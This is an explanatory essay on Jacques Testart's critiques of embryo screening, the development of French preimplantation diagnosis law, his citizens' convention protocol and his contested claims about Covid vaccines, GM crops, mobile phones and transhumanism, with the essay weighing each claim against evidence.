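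He conceded more on the third objection. He said that vaccination would have passed an ethical review after a short delay because its benefits were so clear, but that IVF would have had a harder time. His team had used the nutrient fluid B2 without knowing whether it was safe for human embryos. Jean-Pierre Ozil, a researcher at INRA, later showed in mice that changing the calcium or potassium level for a few minutes on the day of fertilisation altered birth weight. Testart said that people would not have dared to try IVF if they had known this beforehand. He still thought that science needed to be slowed down more than sped up, and that parliament should discuss laboratory-made eggs while the technique worked only in mice.

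Doctors who practise PGD see it mainly as a way to spare couples a late and painful decision. *Diagnostic prénatal et diagnostic pré-implantatoire* (Steffann, Feyereisen and colleagues, 2005) describes it as an option for couples with a high risk of passing on a genetic disease, who can avoid prenatal testing and a possible abortion. These couples have to go through IVF, which many of them would not otherwise need. For a couple with one known mutation, PGD serves much the same purpose as a prenatal test, but earlier, and Testart's rule would allow it. The disagreement is about couples who want to know more than whether an embryo carries that mutation.

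Frydman takes the other side of that disagreement. Pièces et main d'œuvre quote an account from 2017 in which he encouraged a couple to seek a test that French law denied them and gave them addresses abroad. They went to England. As early as 1991, he had complained about people who stirred up fears of eugenics to call for laws.

Frydman has since begun to sound a little like Testart. In *La Tyrannie de la reproduction* (2024), he wrote that reproduction had become a market in which supply feeds demand, and wondered whether recent advances were progress or the beginnings of *Brave New World*. Testart had said in 1986 that IVF research was creating new needs and new fears. But Frydman worried more about the market and surrogacy than about embryo testing, and in the same book he called the growth of knowledge about life irrepressible.

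### The purpose of IVF

Pièces et main d'œuvre complain, on the contrary, that Testart never went far enough. They think IVF led straight to embryo selection and artificial eggs, and that he has attacked these consequences while still claiming credit for IVF. Testart replied that he had never disowned his contribution to IVF, ICSI or embryo freezing. He wrote that a physical deficiency deserves help, whether glasses, an organ transplant or psychotherapy. He has long had reservations about anonymous donors and strongly opposes surrogacy, but IVF requires neither.

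He made a similar distinction in 2018, when he said that IVF makes up for something a couple lacks, so it is medicine and not an enhancement. He added that it does not improve the species, since many IVF children would inherit their parents' defects and need IVF themselves. This is doubtful as a general claim, because some male infertility is inherited but fallopian tube blockages caused by infection are not.

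Testart's distinction between treating infertility and selecting children is reasonable, and he has kept to it for forty years. But it doesn't fully answer the charge, because he helped make possible the practice he opposes. PGD depends on IVF, and works better with the spare embryos that hormone treatment produces and freezing preserves. He also thinks doctors now overuse IVF, and told the deputies that one in three IVF procedures had no real medical reason.

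According to Testart, Robert Edwards told him in 1978, around the time of Louise Brown's birth, that the final purpose of IVF was not to treat infertility but to supply perfectly matched "spare parts". Doctors would split an embryo in two, transfer one half and freeze the other, although nobody could yet freeze a human embryo. Testart said that Edwards explained this with wild enthusiasm and that the idea revolted him, although he expected doctors to adopt it eventually.

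Testart told the deputies this story from memory, forty years after the conversation and after Edwards had died. It is hard to believe that infertility was only a pretext for Edwards, who had spent a decade trying to treat it. But the conversation, as Testart remembers it, helps to explain why he took "perversions" of IVF seriously in 1986, when most of them were still impossible. He called Edwards a "scientist" in the sense of the French *scientiste*, someone who believes that only science can improve the human condition. Testart defines progress as people living better, and does not count a new technique as progress just because many customers buy it.

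### Forty years of embryo testing

Testart has been broadly right about the direction of embryo testing, but it developed more slowly than he expected. When his ten years were up, in 1996, no French couple could have PGD in France. A 1994 law allowed it, but only for couples at risk of having a child with a particularly serious and incurable genetic disease. Doctors also had to have identified the exact anomaly in one of the parents, as Espace éthique's *Le pronostic préimplantatoire* explains. The government had still not issued the necessary decree by mid-1997, and the first French birth after PGD came in 2000.

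It took place under Frydman, whose hospital at Clamart became one of three authorised centres. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Techniquement les résultats sont encourageants* gives Clamart's results up to the end of 2009:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests | 1,889 |
| Couples accepted | 1,081 |
| Couples who began ovarian stimulation | 852 |
| Rounds of stimulation | 1,056 |
| Pregnancies | 155 |
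| Deliveries | 126 |
| Children born | 151 |

That was far more than the CCNE's few cases a year, but far below the general demand Testart had predicted. Only about one round of stimulation in eight ended in a delivery. At that rate, few fertile couples would choose PGD without a serious reason, so the hardship of IVF has limited the use of PGD, as he said it would.

The permitted uses did widen. In 2004 parliament allowed parents to select a healthy embryo that could also become a donor for a sick brother or sister, as Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Les limites du dépistage* recounts. Doctors also began to use PGD for predispositions, genes that make a disease more likely but not certain. These uses still concern illness, and French law has required for more than thirty years that the disease be particularly serious. Testart's claim that the rules only loosen is fair, but they have loosened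 slowly.

The next change may be larger. On 2 December 2026, deputies passed a bill to allow chromosome screening of IVF embryos in certain cases (Claereboudt, *PMA : les députés votent l'autorisation du diagnostic préimplantatoire des aneuploïdies*, 2026). The vote was 121 to 26, with 8 abstentions, according to *On n'inscrit pas dans le droit commun un acte médical* (2026), from Gènéthique, a site that campaigns against the practice. A week earlier, the Conseil d'État had confirmed that a clinical trial of the same screening was illegal (Gènéthique, *Le Conseil d'Etat confirme l'illégalité d'un essai sur le DPI-A*, 2026). The bill has passed only its first reading and is not yet law.

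Chromosome screening aims to avoid transfers that would fail or end in miscarriage. In 2004 Testart cited an estimate that half of IVF embryos have a chromosomal anomaly, and noted that almost all of these are lost naturally before birth. Screening therefore mostly removes embryos that would never have become children, which may be why he was willing to exempt it in 1999. It would also bring genetic testing to couples with no known hereditary disease. In 2018 he objected to a proposal to test embryos "at risk" of developing badly, because it could cover every couple whose previous IVF attempt had failed, or about 80 per cent of couples. The 2026 bill is compatible with the rule he proposed in 1999, but close to the proposal he opposed in 2018.

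The medical case for screening is also weak so far. A 2021 Cochrane review pooled the available trials and found no good evidence that screening changed the rate of live births or miscarriages. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le diagnostic préimplantatoire n'est pas la solution miracle attendue* reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine and the British regulator both consider the benefit unproven. Some older women with many embryos may still benefit from screening.

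American firms such as Genomic Prediction and Orchid go well beyond chromosomes and sell polygenic screening, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate an embryo's risk of common diseases. In 2025 another American firm, Nucleus Genomics, began offering to compare embryos by predicted height and intelligence. Testart warned about this kind of ranking, and his one-mutation rule would prohibit it. Touraine's assurance that PGD had never moved towards desirable traits no longer holds worldwide. But customers still have to go through IVF and usually have only a few embryos to compare, and the scores predict such traits poorly.

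Laboratory-made eggs would change that, but they are not ready. In 2016 researchers in Japan bred mice from eggs made from skin cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs, made the eggs shed half of their chromosomes and fertilised them. A few developed for about six days, but with abnormal chromosomes. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so even a perfected version of the method would not give couples the hundreds of embryos that Testart's forecast depends on.

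## What has he done and argued as a "critic of science"?

Testart wanted parliament to limit embryo testing, but he doubted that deputies could judge such techniques alone, with incomplete information and under pressure from lobbyists. From the late 1990s he looked for other ways to decide what laboratories should work on. Dominique Voynet, the Green environment minister, gave him his first public office, as chair of the Commission française du développement durable, which advised the government on sustainable development. Testart's *Réflexions pour un monde vivable* (2003) dates this to 1999. In the later interview with Pratiques he said 2000, and added that Voynet, whom he didn't know, wanted someone who would upset people.

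The commission met every month for three years. Testart says that the ministry under the next, right-wing government refused to publish the commission's report, and that the members resigned over censorship. *Commission française du développement durable*, the Assemblée nationale's record of a deputy's written question in October 2003, confirms that the president and most members had resigned. In its answer, the government ignored the resignations and said that the members' terms had expired on 25 May 2003, that a decree of 28 October had abolished the commission, and that a new council of 90 people would take over. A similar question in June 2003 described the resignations as recent, so the members probably left shortly before their terms expired.

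In 2002 Testart co-founded Sciences Citoyennes ("Citizen Sciences"), an association that wants citizens to have a say in research. He is now its honorary president. *Recherche et chercheurs en mouvement*, an interview in the journal *ContreTemps* from about 2005, also introduced him as president of Inf'OGM, which monitors genetically modified organisms, and as a member of the scientific council of ATTAC, an association that campaigns against free-market globalisation.

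### Research made to order

Testart calls research "technoscience" when it aims from the start at a marketable technique. He told *ContreTemps* that industry chooses the subjects and that ministries and research institutes pass them on to public laboratories through calls for proposals. Everyone works on the same few subjects because there is a market for them and nobody wants to fall behind. Public money pays for results that companies take over. He thought it might almost be better if such research were private, since the companies would at least have to pay for it. Researchers still sometimes use the laboratory's equipment to follow their own curiosity, which he calls "truant research".

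Testart argued that citizens are the last to be consulted about research. He gave the example of Minatec, a nanotechnology centre in Grenoble, which he said had hired sociologists and psychologists to learn what the public would put up with, not what it wanted. In 2015 he answered the many researchers who say that society is free to accept or reject their results. He said that taxpayers had largely paid for those results, and that citizens could have been asked at the outset, when someone chose the goal.

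Testart wanted the state to set aside a fixed share of the budget for fundamental research and to check only that the work really was fundamental. Citizens would help set the direction of all other research. He also wanted members of associations to be able to do paid work in laboratories, much as Canadian universities already worked with community groups.

That check is the weak point. In a November 2021 talk, *La recherche entre guerres sanitaires et décroiscience*, Testart noted that scientists had known about messenger RNA since 1961 and began testing vaccines based on it in animals in 1990. The early work would have counted as fundamental. For the next thirty years the research had a practical aim but poor prospects, and a citizens' panel would have had to decide whether to keep funding it. Expert committees did not do well at this either, repeatedly turning down grant applications from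 Katalin Karikó, who later shared a Nobel Prize for making the vaccines possible.

### Fifteen citizens and three weekends

Testart's method for consulting citizens grew out of an experiment by his commission. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of such exercises, 16 citizens met in Paris between December 2001 and February 2002 to discuss climate change. They made 36 recommendations, including a tax on aviation fuel, lower speed limits and a gradual end to nuclear power. They made none on farming, because their public debate had not covered it. The government seems to have ignored all the recommendations, but Testart was "bluffé" (astonished) by how well the citizens had worked.

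The Danish Board of Technology had developed the format in the 1980s, and organisers elsewhere had changed it as they pleased. Testart wanted a fixed protocol, which would make it harder for a government to call any friendly gathering a citizens' conference. He spent two years comparing past examples with the jurists Marie-Angèle Hermitte and Dominique Rousseau and the sociologist Michel Callon. In 2007 Sciences Citoyennes published the result as a draft bill for a "citizens' convention". It works as follows:

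1. A sponsor with the power to act on the answer asks one or a few precise questions about a controversial subject, and allows nine months for the whole process.
2. The organisers draw about 200 names from the electoral roll. They leave out anyone who is unwilling or has a personal stake, and put together a panel of about fifteen people who differ as much as possible.
3. A steering committee, independent of the sponsor, plans the panel's training. Its members include specialists who disagree about the subject, and they must all accept the programme.
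4. The panel spends a first weekend learning the basic facts and a second, some weeks later, listening to experts with opposing views.
5. On a third weekend the citizens hold a public debate and question people they have chosen themselves.
6. They write their opinion behind closed doors, with only a neutral facilitator in the room.

The citizens stay anonymous until they deliver their opinion, so that lobbyists cannot find them. The organisers film the proceedings, and an outsider evaluates them afterwards. Sciences Citoyennes' *What is a Citizens Convention?* describes a European version in which parliament must either adopt the recommendations or explain why it will not.

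The rule that the steering committee must agree is the best safeguard in the protocol, because it gives each side a veto over a biased programme. But it also lets one side, such as a company that would rather have no debate, block the convention.

### Can so few people speak for a nation?

Testart raised this objection himself at the 2018 hearing in the Assemblée nationale. He answered that the number of people mattered less than the conditions in which they formed their opinion. Voters in a referendum or people answering a poll may know little about the subject, and those who come to a public meeting often have something to gain. Sciences Citoyennes accepts that a statistically representative group would need at least a thousand people. It aims for a diverse group instead, and thinks fifteen people are enough.

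He also proposed holding several conventions on the same question at once, each with its own citizens, experts and steering committee. Whatever they all recommended would have "almost the force of law", though parliament would still vote on it and have to justify rejecting it.

A calculation shows why the second answer is better than the first. Suppose 60 per cent of the population would support a measure after going through the training. A random panel of fifteen would still have a majority against it about 21 per cent of the time. If three such panels all agreed, they would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. But they would agree only half the time, so parliament would often get no clear answer. A single panel of 150 would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

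Holding more panels does not help if their members are unrepresentative. People who volunteer to spend three weekends discussing embryo research may think differently from those who refuse. A critic in Revue Politique et Parlementaire doubts how far chance decided the membership of France's recent conventions, and whether the organisers balanced them on the characteristics that matter most. According to the CESE, the state's economic, social and environmental council, a polling company recruited the 2025 convention by ringing random telephone numbers, looking for volunteers and then balancing the panel on six criteria, including sex, age and education. The method is reasonable, but it does not correct for differences of opinion between volunteers and everyone else.

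### The conventions France has held

President Macron has launched three national conventions, all much larger than Testart's. The first, on climate, had 150 citizens, who began work in October 2019 and delivered 149 recommendations in June 2020 (*Démocratie délibérative et transition écologique*, 2024). Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". When the citizens met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The Senate bill *visant à inscrire les conventions citoyennes dans la Constitution* (Chantrel, Monier and colleagues, 2025) cites their disappointment as a reason for reform.

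The second convention, on the end of life, brought together 184 citizens in 2022 and 2023. A 2021 law had put the CESE in charge of conventions, and the governance committee included two members of the climate panel (La Grande Conversation's *Deux conventions citoyennes* (2023)). About three-quarters of the citizens favoured some form of assisted dying, and in May 2025, at first reading, deputies passed a bill to allow it. Polls had shown similar support for years, so the convention may have made it politically safer for politicians to back the change more than it changed their minds. The third, on how children spend their time, had 130 members.

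These conventions support Testart on two points. Ordinary people worked through complicated subjects and produced detailed proposals, and a sponsor that makes no binding commitment can drop the ones it dislikes. The conventions did not test his protocol, because their panels were about ten times larger and the climate members were not anonymous. Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020) observed that the words "convention" and "conference" covered very different practices. Testart had made the same complaint in 2007, and he repeated it in 2018, when the CCNE set up a "citizens' committee" for the bioethics debate instead of the conference that the law required.

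His association, Sciences Citoyennes, has got further with parliament than he did alone. In 2020 it proposed that citizens' conventions give their opinion on how the state divides its research budget, arguing that this was a political question and not one for experts (Sciences Citoyennes, 2020). It drafted a constitutional bill in 2024 with the deputy Hendrik Davi and the senator Yan Chantrel, according to Collectif des associations citoyennes' *Les conventions citoyennes* (2025). Davi introduced a version in January 2025, and Dominique Voynet was among the deputies who signed it.

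That text, *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant l'instauration de conventions citoyennes* (2025), keeps the anonymity but lets conventions do more than give an opinion. A convention could introduce a bill, and the first chamber would have to vote on it within six months. If the two chambers disagreed, members of the convention would fill half the seats on the committee that looks for a compromise. Chantrel's Senate version, from December 2025, also lets conventions introduce bills but drops the anonymity and the committee seats. Either would be hard to pass, because a constitutional amendment proposed by members of parliament needs both chambers to approve the same text and then a referendum.

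### Covid-19

Testart did not think a convention could handle an emergency, because conventions need established facts. In the 2021 talk he proposed a "citizens' information panel" for the pandemic instead. Its members, again chosen by lot, would have had time, access to every document and the right to question experts. They would have sorted true from false in the scientific data and published their findings daily. He dismissed the government's citizens' panel on vaccination as a way to win acceptance for a policy the government had already chosen. That year he also published "Covid-19: Make way for an enlightened citizenry!" in the journal *Futuribles* (Cairn.info).

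This proposal fits badly with what he has said elsewhere. He told the health magazine In Vivo that judging the quality of scientific work takes scientific training, while anyone may judge an innovation that affects people's lives. That division is sensible, but under his proposal laypeople on the information panel would have judged the quality of scientific work.

The talk contains a serious factual mistake. Testart welcomed the vaccines as fairly effective and rarely harmful, but said the emergency had allowed their makers to skip the required trials of efficacy and safety. Pfizer and BioNTech had tested theirs in a trial of about 44,000 people before regulators authorised it, and Moderna in one of about 30,000. The companies saved time by overlapping the stages of testing, and regulators accepted a shorter follow-up than usual. Testart also called a laboratory origin for the virus a "now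 solid" hypothesis. In 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group said it could not rule this out, but most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin.

### Whistleblowers

Sciences Citoyennes campaigned from the start for whistleblowers, since a panel can discuss a danger only if someone reports it. At a conference it held around 2004, workers, researchers and vets gave similar accounts of noticing a problem and telling a local newspaper, after which their boss summoned them and their colleagues turned against them. Some had lost their marriages or ended up in psychiatric hospitals. Testart admitted that a few seemed paranoid, but wasn't sure they had been so beforehand. He accepted that a legal status for whistleblowers would also protect some cranks, but thought an investigation with opposing experts would identify them.

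The association drafted a law, which the Greens took up once they had enough seats. Testart complained in 2015 that the Socialists, under pressure from lobbies, had disfigured it. France had "five or six" whistleblower laws, each for its own field, and he called them completely ineffective. He thought none would have covered Irène Frachon, the lung specialist who exposed the deadly side effects of the drug Mediator, or André Cicolella, a chemist who lost his job over his work on toxic solvents.

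A 2016 French law created a single status for whistleblowers in all fields, and a 2022 law strengthened it. The status covers anyone who, in good faith and without direct payment, reports a crime, a breach of the law or a threat to the public interest. Whistleblowers may now go to an outside authority without telling their employer first. They may go public if the authority fails to act in time or if the danger is serious and imminent. An employer who punishes them must prove that it had another reason. Frachon's warning about Mediator would very probably qualify today.

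Testart's other demand remains unmet. He wanted one high authority to both protect whistleblowers and investigate their warnings, because protecting them achieves little if nobody checks what they said. In France, an ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, protects whistleblowers, and a separate commission passes health and environmental warnings on to ministers but does not investigate them itself.

### Modified crops and mobile phones

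Testart told *ContreTemps* that genetic modification "doesn't even work" except in single-celled organisms. He said that when a modified plant did what its makers wanted, the effect lasted two or three years at most, until weeds and insects adapted. He did not oppose research on such plants, and thought it might produce a useful one by luck. But he wanted the trials kept indoors, and told a parliamentary inquiry that a country able to build a nuclear aircraft carrier could build a big enough greenhouse.

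The first claim is wrong. American farmers plant modified varieties on more than 90 per cent of their maize, cotton and soya land, and they would not keep buying seed that failed. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that, on average, modified crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and cut pesticide use by 37 per cent. Farmers in Hawaii have grown a papaya that resists a devastating virus since 1998.

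He was partly right about resistance. Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues reviewed 25 years of data on crops that make their own insecticide, covering 73 combinations of pest, country and toxin. By 2020, insects had become resistant enough to make the crop less effective against them in 26 of these combinations, but had not become any less vulnerable in 30. Weeds that survive the herbicide glyphosate are also a major problem. In a 2016 review, the US National Academies found no greater risk to health from genetically modified foods than from others, but also no sign that modification had made national yields grow faster. These findings don't settle who benefits from modified crops, which is the question Testart usually wants to argue about.

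Testart had less evidence for his claim about mobile phones. In a 2015 article, he listed the dangers of asbestos and mobile phones as scientific truths that activists had passed on while institutions denied them. He was right about asbestos, but in 2011 the WHO's cancer agency had classed phone radiation as only "possibly" carcinogenic. In 2024, Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 studies of people for the WHO and found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, even after ten or more years of use. A later review for the WHO did find good evidence of tumours in male rats, though the animals' whole bodies had received stronger radiation than a phone user normally gets. Further research is justified, but the danger to people is unproven.

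### "Militant"

Testart's 2015 article was mainly a complaint about the press. *Le Monde* had given him its front page in 1986 and remained willing to publish him for years. But by 2015, he wrote, most leading newspapers had been refusing his articles for a decade. A journalist at *Le Monde* explained that editors now saw him as a militant. He blamed the papers' adoption of free-market ideas, but also his own website, launched in 2007, where he called himself a "critic of science", which researchers took as a provocation.

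No editor's account is on record, and some editors may well have disliked his politics. But he gave them another reason in the same article, where he wrote that a militant's vocation is to exaggerate and that militants take shortcuts and caricature the facts to win approval. He added that researchers often exaggerate too, out of necessity, and that the public should hear both sides. An editor could fairly have asked for evidence before printing his remarks on phones.

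Testart still had public outlets for his views. Seuil, a large publisher, released books by him in 2014, 2015 and 2018. The CESE questioned him in 2018 for a study of the dialogue between science and society (CESE's *Jacques TESTART (INSERM)* (2018)). At the parliamentary hearing that year, the deputy Jean-François Mbaye remarked on how much media attention his views on transhumanism received.

### Repair or augmentation

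Those views were the subject of *Au péril de l'humain* ("Humanity in Peril"), which Testart published in 2018 with the journalist Agnès Rousseaux. Mbaye asked him whether anyone could draw a clear, objective line between medicine and transhumanism, the movement to take people beyond their natural limits with technology. Testart called this the fundamental question. Repair makes up for something a person or couple lacks, as he says IVF does. Augmentation gives people what humans do not naturally have, such as a much longer life or a better memory.

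He then described a case that blurs the line. Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur whom Testart called the "pope" of French transhumanism, predicts that doctors will restore sight to blind people and could make it sharper than normal. Testart asked why doctors who gave blind people sharper sight would refuse it to people who already see well. He did not say where the line should fall, and proposed that citizens' conventions decide.

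Vaccination is a harder case for him. The rapporteur, Jean-Louis Touraine, called it a form of transhumanism because it gives healthy people resistance they would otherwise lack. Testart defended it on the grounds that its benefits were clear. That is a good reason to vaccinate, but it does not make vaccination a repair. The British philosopher John Harris has used the same example to argue that the distinction between repair and enhancement does not matter morally, and that interventions should be judged by whether they do more good than harm.

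Other defenders of enhancement have gone further. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test": anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good and, if not, explain why the present level is the best. Alexandre's argument is more about competition. In *La Guerre des intelligences* (2017), he predicted that people would have to raise their intelligence, through embryo selection or brain implants, to keep up with artificial intelligence.

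Testart's best answer is the one he gave the deputies. He said that transhumanists claim to control effects that nobody can predict, and he warned of biological inequality and pressure to conform. These objections do not depend on the line between repair and augmentation. Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks of a change can be a reason to keep things as they are. Competition strengthens Testart's worry about conformity, because parents who fear their child will fall behind are not choosing very freely.

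In 2022 he returned to heredity with "The quest of purity", an essay on genetic testing in *Esprit*. In 2024, in his mid-eighties, he was still answering his critics at Pièces et main d'œuvre.
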